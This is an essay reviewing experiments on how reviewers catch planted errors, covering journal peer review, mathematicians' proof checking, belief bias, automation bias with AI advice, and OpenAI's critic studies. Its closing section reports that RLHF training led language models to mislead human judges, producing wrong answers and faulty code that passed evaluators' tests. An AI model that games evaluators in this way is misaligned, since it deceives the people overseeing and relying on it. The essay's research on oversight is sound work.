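In Fox News' *Journal experts prefer splashy findings*, Vernon Tolo, then editor of *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, offered an innocent explanation for the recommendations. He said surgeons are keener to see something in print if it could change their practice. That would be a defensible reason to prefer the positive paper. But as Leopold pointed out, it doesn't justify a higher mark for an identical methods section, and it doesn't explain why reviewers reported fewer errors.

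Leopold thinks that reviewers were looking for reasons to endorse the positive findings and reject the others. Reviewers who liked the result may have read less carefully. Or reviewers of both versions may have read with the same care, but those who had decided to reject the no-difference paper wrote down small mistakes that they would otherwise have let pass. Only the first explanation would mean that a welcome result makes people check less.

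The published averages put some limits on the second explanation. Suppose that everyone who recommended publication reported 0.41 errors on average, whichever version they had read. For the no-difference version to average 0.85, the 20% of its reviewers who did not recommend it would have had to report about 2.6 of the five errors each, more than six times as many as everyone else. This is possible, but reviewers who rejected the invented migraine trial reported only a little over twice as many major errors as those who accepted it. More likely, some of the reviewers who recommended the no-difference version also found more errors in it.

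Another possibility is that a disappointing result makes reviewers more critical of everything. They would then make more stock complaints about the no-difference paper, some of which would match planted errors by chance, and these matches would no longer cancel out between the two versions. In signal detection terms, their threshold for complaining would have dropped, but they would be no better at telling errors from sound passages. The lower methods score fits this explanation, but it could also be a fair reaction to the extra errors reviewers found, if some of them concerned the methods. To separate these explanations, the team would have needed copies of both versions without planted errors, so that they could count complaints about passages where nothing was wrong.

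An experiment outside peer review suggests that a result can affect the search for errors itself. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) studied people applying for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. The applicants completed a coding task in which it was easy to make a particular simple mistake. They had good reason to want correct code whatever the result, and they had no verdict to justify. For some of them, chosen at random, the mistake led to a result that looked as expected, and for others it led to a surprising one. Applicants were about 20% more likely to detect the mistake when the result was surprising.

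It is sensible to check harder after a surprising result, because surprise is some evidence of a mistake. But if people mostly look for errors when they dislike or disbelieve an answer, the errors that survive will tend to support what they already thought. *Publication Prejudices*, an earlier experiment on journal reviewers, uses the term "confirmatory bias" for the underlying tendency to seek out and attend to whatever supports one's beliefs. The same bias can affect a philosopher reading an argument for a conclusion she has long defended, or an applicant whose code gave the expected number.

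The design can show that a feature changes scrutiny without showing why. Povl Riis, a former editor of a Danish medical journal, told Science News about an experiment in which Scandinavian reviewers received a paper either in English or in their own language. They rated the English version as stronger and more often missed the errors Riis had planted. Perhaps English made the paper seem more important, and the reviewers relaxed. But reading in a foreign language takes more effort, which could make errors harder to spot even if the reviewers were trying just as hard.

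### Famous authors, named or hidden

Leopold later used the same method to test the effect of authors' names, in a study whose lead author was Kanu Okike, a surgeon in Hawaii. The team invented a study of communication and safety during surgery, put five subtle errors in it and sent it to reviewers for *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. Some reviewers saw the names of the supposed authors, two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, according to HealthDay's *Reviewers more likely to accept single blind manuscripts* (2016). The others received the same text with no names. The journal suited this test because it lets authors choose whether to hide their identity, and its reviewers are used to both kinds of paper.

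The University of Washington's entry in the trial register, *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*, lists three predictions: reviewers who saw the famous names would recommend publication more often, give the methods section a higher score and find fewer of the planted errors. The researchers did not register the trial in advance, because they feared that reviewers would find the entry. Without advance registration, researchers can adjust their predictions after seeing the data, but the prediction about errors failed, so it can't have been invented to match the result.

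The 62 reviewers who saw the authors' names found about as many errors as the 57 who didn't. In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016), Okike said that reviewers in both groups found fewer than one of the five errors on average. Yet 87% of the reviewers who saw the names recommended publication, compared with 68% of those who didn't.

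The equal error counts are limited evidence that a famous name doesn't affect how carefully reviewers check. Reviewers found almost none of the errors, so a famous name could hardly have lowered the count. Okike also suggested that they may have been concentrating on larger issues than what he called typos. A famous name might still discourage reviewers from looking for errors they normally catch, such as biased randomisation.

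The trial was also fairly small. If the number of errors found varied between reviewers about as much as counts of rare, independent events usually do, a gap as wide as the one between the two antibiotic papers would have been about three standard errors. The team would probably have noticed a gap that wide, but could easily have missed one half the size. The result is therefore decent evidence that famous names did not halve the number of errors found, and weak evidence that they had no effect.

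Godlee's earlier study at the *BMJ* supports this finding, since it found the same thing with a different paper and more serious errors. But names may have made the *BMJ* reviewers' verdicts harsher, while they made the orthopaedic reviewers' verdicts kinder. One would expect this if the effect of a name depends on whose it is.

We can't tell from Okike's trial how much of the effect on verdicts came from fame. A reader who commented on the Retraction Watch interview pointed out that no version of the manuscript named unknown authors. At a journal where authors decide whether to hide their names, a reviewer might suspect that anonymous authors had little to gain from revealing them. Some of the 19-point gap could therefore be a penalty for anonymity rather than a reward for prestige.

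### Deference that affects only the verdict

If reviewers who saw the authors' names accepted the paper more often but found as few errors as those who did not, then missing more errors does not explain their higher acceptance rate. In that case, deference can affect reviewers' verdicts without affecting their search for errors.

It could do so in at least two ways. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong may assume that the parts she didn't check are sound because she trusts the authors. A reviewer who has found an error may think it minor because she believes the authors are competent. Either would produce the published acceptance rates. The table gives invented numbers for 100 reviewers in each group, of whom 30 find at least one planted error and 70 find none.

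| Who accepts the paper | Names hidden | Names shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust in the unchecked parts** | | |
| Of the 70 who found no error | 51 | 70 |
| Of the 30 who found an error | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 68 | 87 |
| **Forgiveness of known errors** | | |
| Of the 70 who found no error | 61 | 61 |
| Of the 30 who found an error | 7 | 26 |
| Total | 68 | 87 |

An experimenter who reported only the average number of errors found and the overall acceptance rate could not tell whether reviewers were trusting what they hadn't checked or forgiving errors they knew about. She would have to break down the verdicts by what each reviewer had found. If reviewers are trusting what they haven't checked, an editor should ask them which parts they checked. He can judge for himself how serious the errors are by reading the reviewers' comments if they are forgiving errors they know about.

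Neither habit is necessarily foolish. Experienced surgeons may well make fewer mistakes than unknown ones, and someone who had to decide alone whether to believe the paper could reasonably take that into account. But an editor usually already knows who the authors are. If he trusts them because they are famous, and then trusts them more because a reviewer approved the paper, he may be counting their fame twice. Asking more reviewers doesn't help, since they all see the same names. Their approvals would then share a cause unrelated to the text, much like the agreement of Goldman's follower with the guru.

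The acceptance rates also limit how much an editor can learn from an approval about errors of this kind. Goldman's likelihood ratio also requires the approval rate for a version without the planted errors, which nobody measured but which can't be more than 100%. An approval can therefore multiply the odds that the paper is free of such errors by at most 1 / 0.87, or about 1.15, with the famous names showing, and by at most 1 / 0.68, or about 1.47, with the names hidden. For the positive version of the antibiotics trial, the maximum is 1 / 0.973, or about 1.03, so an editor who began at even odds should end up no more than 51% confident that the paper is free of such errors.

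A study of deference therefore needs to record both verdicts and errors. If Okike's team had only counted errors, they would have concluded that famous names make no difference to reviewers, and with verdicts alone they might have assumed that the names made reviewers careless. Deference can also make readers careless, as it seems to have done among the lay readers in Nahar and colleagues' labelling experiment.

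A fuller design would vary the errors as well as the names. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) varied the flaw. Some of its 108 participants saw a flawed version of a paper and later a corrected one, while the others saw only the correct version. The study tested whether a bad first impression persists after a correction, so the researchers first had to confirm that the flaws made the paper seem worse, which they did. These flaws were as damaging as the researchers could make them, unlike the slips in the surgical papers.

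Testing planted errors and famous names together would take four versions of a manuscript, with and without the errors and with and without the names. If the names make reviewers trust what they haven't checked, they should raise acceptance of both the clean and flawed versions, unless acceptance of the clean one is already close to 100%. If the names make reviewers forgive the planted errors, they should raise acceptance of only the flawed version.

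## Flawed proofs and named authors: how mathematicians judge arguments

Mathematics is a closer comparison for philosophy than medicine is, because reviewers in both mathematics and philosophy judge arguments that don't rest on data. A mathematician can in principle check everything in a proof, while a medical reviewer has to take much of a paper on trust because she can't see the patients or repeat the trial.

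### The same argument with and without a famous name

Nobody knows whether the decimal expansion of π contains a million sevens in a row. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medalist, once gave a short argument that it does. The digits of π behave much like random digits. In a random sequence, a run of a million sevens should begin at about one place in every 10^1,000,000, so an endless sequence should eventually contain one. Gowers described the argument as convincing but not a proof.

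In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) asked 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates how far this argument persuaded them, from 0 to 100%. About half, chosen at random, were told that Gowers was the author. The participants also rated a textbook proof about the size of the nth prime and a picture that J. E. Littlewood had offered as the only proof needed of a theorem about repeatedly applying a function. Two more experiments tested 71 and 214 mathematicians, and the first of these replaced the textbook proof with a harder one by George Pólya.

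The table gives the mathematicians' average ratings, first without the author's name and then with it.

| Argument | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevens in π (Gowers) | 36 → 46 | 28 → 40 | 24 → 36 |
| Picture (Littlewood) | 36 → 53 | 40 → 64 | 36 → 48 |
| Formal proof (textbook) | 82 → 80 | – | 90 → 84 |
| Formal proof (Pólya) | – | 79 → 79 | – |

Naming Gowers or Littlewood raised mathematicians' ratings every time, but naming the source of a formal proof never did. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that a name influences only readers who are still unsure after reading the argument. Littlewood's name did not raise students' ratings of his picture, which fits this explanation because they had already made up their minds. Many of them commented that their teachers had told them a picture is not a proof.

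Only 60 mathematicians rated Pólya's formal proof, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of his name runs from about −15 to +15 points, so an effect as large as Gowers's could have gone undetected. The two results for the formal textbook proof together give a narrower interval, about −10 to +1, but a textbook has less prestige than a Fields medallist, and the proof was easy. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos expect a famous name to matter when a formal proof is hard enough to leave readers in doubt.

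If they are right, authors' names should matter a lot in philosophy, where readers are rarely as sure of an argument as they are of a short proof.

One participant defended relying on the name, arguing that a reputable mathematician would have mentioned any evidence against the claim. None of the arguments contained a planted error, so the experiments can't show whether a name makes readers overlook one. In the third experiment, however, participants were told to use only the information in the argument, and the names still added 11 or 12 points, so the mathematicians either couldn't ignore the names or didn't try to.

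The ratings are hard to interpret. One mathematician gave the argument about π 2% because he would have rejected it as a referee, while another gave it 80% because he would have been surprised if the claim were false. In *How persuaded are you?* (2008), Inglis and Mejia-Ramos list at least five ways of understanding such a question. They also found, in *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics* (2009), that a visual argument became more persuasive when text described the picture. The text may have helped some readers understand the picture, but it may also have just made the argument look more like a proof.

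Unknown authors can have the opposite effect. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, showed nine mathematicians proofs with some small steps removed. They first said that a colleague had presented the proofs in a lecture, and later that a student had written them. Most of the mathematicians accepted the colleague's proofs but were more critical of the student's. Everyone heard about the colleague first, though, so some may have noticed more gaps because they were reading the proofs again. Teachers also have a good reason to demand more from a student, because they want to know whether the student could have supplied the missing steps.

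### Proofs with definite errors

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, gave mathematicians an argument with a planted error. The theorem states that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes. Multiply them all together and add 4.
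2. The result also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.
3. Every number that leaves a remainder of 1 has a prime factor that also leaves a remainder of 1.
4. But none of the primes on the list divides the new number, which is a contradiction.

The theorem is true, but step 3 is false, because 9 leaves a remainder of 1 but its only prime factor is 3. This error ruins the proof. If 5 were the only prime of the right kind, the new number would be 5 + 4 = 9, and there would be no contradiction.

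All eight of Weber's participants rejected the argument. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, later gave it to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University. Both studies also used four short arguments, described as students' work, for the claim that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The table shows how many people called each argument valid.

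| Argument | Weber's mathematicians | Loughborough mathematicians | Loughborough undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error about primes | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
| Student proof with muddled algebra | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Student proof that assumes its conclusion | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Sound but awkward student proof | 7 of 8 | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Student proof with a missing step | 2 of 8 | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
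| Calculus proof | – | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |

Weber's remaining three arguments were sound. Nobody rejected them, but only four of the eight mathematicians called the first one valid, and most ran out of time before reaching the other two.

The 20 mathematicians rejected the three arguments with definite errors in all 60 verdicts. They accepted the sound but awkward proof 14 times out of 20, so their endorsement was strong evidence that an argument had no such error. The undergraduates accepted 61% of the time when the proof was sound and 52% when it was flawed, so an undergraduate's endorsement multiplies the odds of soundness by only about 1.2. The mathematicians' rejections are less reliable than their endorsements. Five of the 12 at Loughborough rejected the sound proof, about the same proportion as among the undergraduates. At least one of them objected to the order and explanation of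 the steps, so clumsy writing can lead an expert to reject a sound argument.

Medical reviewers, by contrast, reported at most about a third of the major errors. But the mathematicians had an easier task, because the arguments were short and the mathematicians were told to judge whether each one was valid. The planted error was also easy to expose by trying examples. The first five numbers above 1 that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 are 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21, and both 9 and 21 are counterexamples to step 3.

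Weber's participants, who thought aloud as they read, often did test examples. There were 225 cases in which they read a statement they could reasonably judge, and in 122 of these they accepted it at once without comment. In another 77 they were unsure at first and then satisfied themselves that it was right, using a proper proof 15 times, an informal argument 33 times and examples alone 19 times. A single example was enough in two cases. A false claim that holds in the first few cases would therefore be much harder for them to catch.

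The same mathematicians described less careful habits in ordinary reading. Three said they often care less about whether a proof is valid than about the insight it offers. One admitted, "when I read papers, I don't read the proofs", and said he would probably just believe a published proof in an unfamiliar field. Four said they were quicker to assume that a strange step was wrong if a student had written it. Greiffenhagen, writing about mathematical peer review, distinguishes reading to appraise a paper from reading to find something useful in it. The perfect score on definite errors therefore doesn't show how often mathematicians check the theorems they rely on.

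### Disagreement over whether a gap is a flaw

The student proof with a missing step goes from n × n = 3x straight to the conclusion that 3 divides n. The student didn't mention why this follows, which is that 3 is prime and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors.

All eight of Weber's participants noticed the gap and knew how to fill it, but they disagreed about whether it made the proof invalid. Five said it did, two said it didn't, and one said it depended on whether the class had already covered the fact about primes. One of the five reasoned that no teacher would set the problem to students who already knew that fact. An experimenter who had planted this gap would have recorded the two acceptances as misses, although both mathematicians had checked the step.

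The calculus proof divided the Loughborough mathematicians evenly. The usual rule for integrating x^k gives x^(k+1)/(k+1), but it fails when k is −1, where the integral is the natural logarithm, ln x. The author adjusts the constant of integration to get (x^(k+1) − 1)/(k+1) and argues that this approaches ln x as k approaches −1. One mathematician wanted to know how the author defined e and the logarithm, since some definitions would make the argument circular. Another thought the proof was probably valid but worried about "a lot of assumptions" left unstated. The author also takes for granted that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit.

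Some mathematicians may have overlooked these problems, or they may have had different standards for how much an author can leave out. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians to judge a calculus proof. The participants disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason others had given for rejecting it. Most did not change their minds, which suggests that they hadn't merely missed the problem. They might also have been reluctant to admit a mistake, but they had been less confident than those who rejected the proof, so one would expect them to be easier to persuade.

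Mathematicians still agree about most ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98% accepted two textbook-style proofs and rejected an argument based only on examples, while 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a visual one. The participants knew that their colleagues might judge the last two differently. Experts therefore seem to agree about clear proofs and clear errors but disagree about unusual methods and missing steps.

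This is a problem for anyone who wants to plant errors in philosophy. Deleting a step is an easy way to damage an argument, but philosophers often leave premises unstated, and a competent reader may supply the missing one without comment. A safer choice is an inference that no extra detail could reasonably rescue, such as the move from "everyone has some goal" to "there is some goal that everyone has". Before using such an error, the experimenter should point it out to other philosophers and confirm that nearly all of them consider it a serious mistake.

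### What eye movements reveal about checking

Inglis and Alcock also tracked their participants' eyes, as researchers have done with radiologists, using cameras hidden in the computer screen.

The mathematicians and undergraduates didn't differ significantly in total reading time, but the undergraduates spent 55% of their time looking at formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians' eyes moved between lines more often, about 79 times per proof compared with 53, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. This is what one would expect if they were working out how each line follows from the one before.

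To test this idea, Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers of the flawed proof about primes went from a line to the previous one and back again. On average, mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at steps that needed a justification than at steps that didn't, and undergraduates 5.0 more times. These figures appear to be totals, and the proof had six steps that needed a justification but only two that didn't. A reader who looked back equally often at every step would therefore also show a difference, and the more often they looked back, the larger it would be. The result is good evidence that mathematicians look back more than undergraduates, but weaker evidence that they concentrate on the steps that need checking.

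Eye movements can also test what experts say about their own reading. Several of Weber's participants said they first read through a proof for the overall picture and then went back for the details. The Loughborough mathematicians, however, took half of their reading time on average to reach the last line. One of them said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she had not done so. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, found no evidence of skimming in research papers either, which counts against the possibility that mathematicians skim only longer texts. Mathematicians may mean something else by an overview, but the mismatch is still another reason for caution about what reviewers recall of their own reading.

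Eye movements are a disputed measure of checking, though. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, compared people's eye movements when they read to judge validity and when they read to understand, and found negligible differences. Perhaps understanding a proof requires much the same checking as validating it, or perhaps eye movements are too crude to tell the two apart. If they are too crude, an eye tracker couldn't show whether a philosopher who endorsed an argument had verified it or only followed it.

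Gaze also can't show whether a check succeeded, as the radiologists who missed the gorilla illustrate. Since all 12 mathematicians rejected the planted error, Inglis and Alcock couldn't test whether experts who looked back more were better at catching it. Gaze is most useful for identifying what a reviewer skipped, since she almost certainly didn't check a line her eyes never rested on.

### When the reader already believes the conclusion

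All three arguments that every mathematician rejected had true conclusions, so the mathematicians evidently distinguished between believing a theorem and accepting a particular proof of it. People without such training often find this difficult and accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, independently varied whether a syllogism's conclusion followed from its premises and whether it was believable. The table illustrates the four combinations with made-up syllogisms.

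| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No reptiles are furry. Some pets are furry. So some pets are not reptiles. | No birds are good swimmers. Some penguins are good swimmers. So some penguins are not birds. |
| Invalid | No reptiles are furry. Some pets are furry. So some reptiles are not pets. | No penguins can fly. Some birds can fly. So some penguins are not birds. |

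The two invalid syllogisms have the same form. The one about penguins has true premises and a false conclusion, so the form can't guarantee the conclusion about reptiles, even though that conclusion happens to be true.

Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015) reports that participants accepted 92% of believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises, but only 46% of unbelievable conclusions that followed and 8% of those that didn't. By Goldman's measure, acceptance of a believable conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of whether the argument is valid. Acceptance of an unbelievable one multiplies the odds of validity by 0.46 / 0.08, or almost six. Similarly, philosophers who endorse an argument against their own position may provide better evidence than those who already agreed with its conclusion.

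Newstead, Pollard and colleagues discuss two explanations of belief bias in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. One is selective scrutiny, in which people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. This would mean that participants who accepted the syllogism about reptiles never checked it. The other is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, in which case those participants may have checked the syllogism by the wrong standard.

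Inspection times offer some evidence against the simplest version of selective scrutiny. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* uses them to argue that people process logic and belief in parallel, notice when the two conflict, and need extra time to resolve it. If so, someone who accepts a bad argument for a welcome conclusion may have had some sense that it was bad.

Training in argument doesn't protect philosophers from every irrelevant influence. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented moral dilemmas, including versions of the trolley problem, in different orders. The order affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, and it also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*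 (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that making participants pause and consider the case in different ways did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue, or said they already had a stable opinion about it, were just as susceptible.

These experiments tested verdicts on cases, and a philosopher who judges trolley cases inconsistently can still notice an invalid inference. The mathematicians' success with false proofs gives us reason to expect that many philosophers would notice invalid inferences too, at least when explicitly asked to check a short argument. But a philosopher's confidence that the order of presentation hasn't affected her is poor evidence that it hasn't, so an experimenter should randomize the order of the texts.

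## AI output with planted mistakes, given to doctors and programmers

Gowers's name made mathematicians more confident in an argument they could not settle themselves, and people may treat a computer's advice similarly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described the bias in aviation and later documented it in medicine. Automation bias is easier to study than deference to a famous colleague because an experimenter can write the computer's advice and choose when it is wrong.

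### Radiologists and a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

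| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Effect of agreement on the odds that the suggestion is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | at least × 0.99 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | at least × 1.08 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | at least × 1.51 |

The last column is Goldman's likelihood ratio, calculated from the other two. The ratios are minimums because a radiologist who got a mammogram wrong may have chosen a third category instead of copying the suggestion. Even so, an inexperienced radiologist's agreement may have been no evidence that the suggestion was right.

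The three groups of radiologists scored within three points of one another when the suggestions were correct, but the very experienced ones were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to get the right answer when the suggestions were wrong. A test with only correct suggestions would have shown little effect of experience.

The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out that nobody in the experiment read mammograms without the supposed AI. Some of the gap of about 60 points between inexperienced radiologists' scores with correct suggestions and with wrong ones may therefore come from correct suggestions raising their scores. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest.

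*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* supplies the missing comparison for a different task, with nine readers assessing the same 20 brain scans with and without an AI's markings. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With nine readers in three groups, one or two unusual people could account for much of this pattern, but the mammography results also point to inexperienced readers as most at risk.

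Incorrect AI advice can also change where radiologists look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median detection rate for cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Readers also looked directly at the cancers less often and for less time, so some of the extra misses were probably what Kundel and Nodine call search errors. In Okike's trial of famous names, deference seems to have affected only the reviewers' verdicts.

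### Doctors and a language model's advice

Unlike a BI-RADS category, a language model's advice can include reasons, which might make a mistake easier to spot or more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or conventional reference material. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The other half received the unmodified recommendations, which provided a comparison without planted errors that the medical journals' experiments lacked.

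Physicians given the clean recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. Both differences were statistically significant after adjustment.

These averages understate the harm because they include the three cases in which everyone received sound advice. If the errors had no effect on those cases, the whole 14-point gap in top diagnoses came from the other three, where the success rate must have dropped by about 29 points, to roughly 62%. On that assumption, the physicians still got the right answer in most of the cases with bad advice. But noticing one error may have led some of them to ignore good advice later, in which case the drop on the cases with bad advice was smaller. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants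 consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors was presumably larger than the average.

The control group matters because doctors and AI systems can make the same mistake independently, for example when symptoms are misleading. An experimenter who counted every shared mistake as deference could overstate how often doctors defer to the AI.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that checking an AI's sources, often a reader's first step in verifying its answer, can backfire. They built CORA, an AI system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, saw CORA's answers and citations, judged whether the citations supported the answers, and then gave a final answer. CORA made the mistakes itself, and the researchers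 did not plant them.

In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. When physicians thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, they kept their own correct answer 23 times out of 25. When they thought at least one did, they kept it only 8 times out of 23. Those who were misled had looked at the sources, so their errors can't be explained simply by a failure to check. It is less certain that the citations caused the errors, because supportive-looking citations were not assigned at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

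In many breast screening programmes, a second reader checks the first reader's opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision when a wrong first opinion came from an AI rather than a human. They may have been more suspicious of the AI, or its mistakes may have been easier to spot. To find out which, an experimenter would have to show the same planted mistake to some readers as an AI's opinion and to others as a colleague's.

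### Flaws planted in summaries and code

AI companies pay people to judge their models' output and use the judgements in training. OpenAI planted flaws to test how well such people check, in 2022 and again in 2024. The models in both studies are now several generations old, but the reviewers were ordinary skilled readers and programmers, whose abilities have presumably changed much less.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people write pairs of summaries about some aspect of a story or article. One summary in each pair was honest, and the other had a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, which the writer recorded. Other people then listed as many criticisms of a summary as they could. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. They found the planted flaw 27%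 of the time, or 45% when they could also see eight criticisms written by an AI model.

Saunders and colleagues planted the flaws because an increase in criticisms could have meant either that people who saw the AI's complaints found more real problems or that they just accepted bad complaints. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged about 73% of the unaided criticisms and 71% of the aided ones to be valid. The AI's help therefore seems to have improved detection without making the reviewers much less discriminating, although the summary writers may have been too strict about criticisms of their own work.

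The 27% is close to the rate at which *BMJ* reviewers reported major errors, but this is probably a coincidence. The summaries were only about a paragraph long, and their reviewers had the original text. However, the writers were trying to hide the flaws, and the reviewers were told to read only as much of the original as they needed.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the test to computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing the code. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the altered programs. They could run the code and look things up, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. Two AI models, ChatGPT and a version trained to criticise code, still caught substantially more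 of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

After reading the contractors' reviews, McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason they missed bugs was that people working without AI wrote fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. Only the first reason suggests a lack of checking, and a reviewer who wrote few comments may still have searched at length. The contractors also reported far fewer false or trivial problems than the models. Since the models that reported more nonexistent bugs also tended to catch more real ones, some of the models' advantage came from reporting possible bugs more readily.

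### Inserted bugs and natural ones

A planted bug has a known location, but the people who insert bugs may not make the same mistakes as a language model. McAleese and colleagues therefore compared inserted bugs with natural ones in ChatGPT's code. For the natural set, they used programs that an earlier reviewer had marked down, citing a clear problem.

The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones and harder for people to catch, partly because the contractors were trying to make them subtle. They had to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team didn't strictly enforce this rule. Also, the natural set contained only bugs that somebody had already caught, so it left out the hardest ones.

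The comparison therefore can't show that planted errors are harder than natural errors in general. Neither set represents the errors that reviewers miss, which are the ones that matter most to someone relying on their reviews. An experimenter in philosophy who collected mistakes from published refutations would face the same problem, since those are all mistakes that some philosopher spotted.

Inserted bugs also differed in kind from natural ones. One version of OpenAI's critic, trained mostly on inserted bugs, learned not to report many types of error that were rare among them. Human reviewers who practise on planted errors might likewise learn to overlook types that are rarely planted. But inserted bugs made reviewers' criticisms easier to score. Contractors often disagreed about which of two criticisms was better, but agreed much more about whether a criticism mentioned a particular known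 bug.

McAleese and colleagues looked for flaws that human reviewers had missed by running the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not involving code, that one reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic claimed to find a problem, a second person read both the answer and the criticism, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second reviewers rated "flawless" answers without seeing any criticism, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, which probably had more faults than most. Still, it is direct evidence that paid reviewers often approved answers containing a problem that a second person accepted as serious once it was pointed out.

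### Models trained on reviewers' approval

An error could also be hard to find because a model has learned what reviewers will accept. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers more convincing. They used tasks with known answers rather than planting errors. In one task, people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, presented with the model's argument for it. In the other, student programmers had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

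| Task | Wrong judgements, before → after training | Wrong outputs approved, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people judging the trained model did worse than chance, although they put in as much effort as with the untrained version. Those given three minutes used all of it for both versions, and the student programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's faulty programs often passed all of these tests. Training had rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, much like the ones the students tended to write, so tests of that kind were of little use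 for catching the errors that remained.

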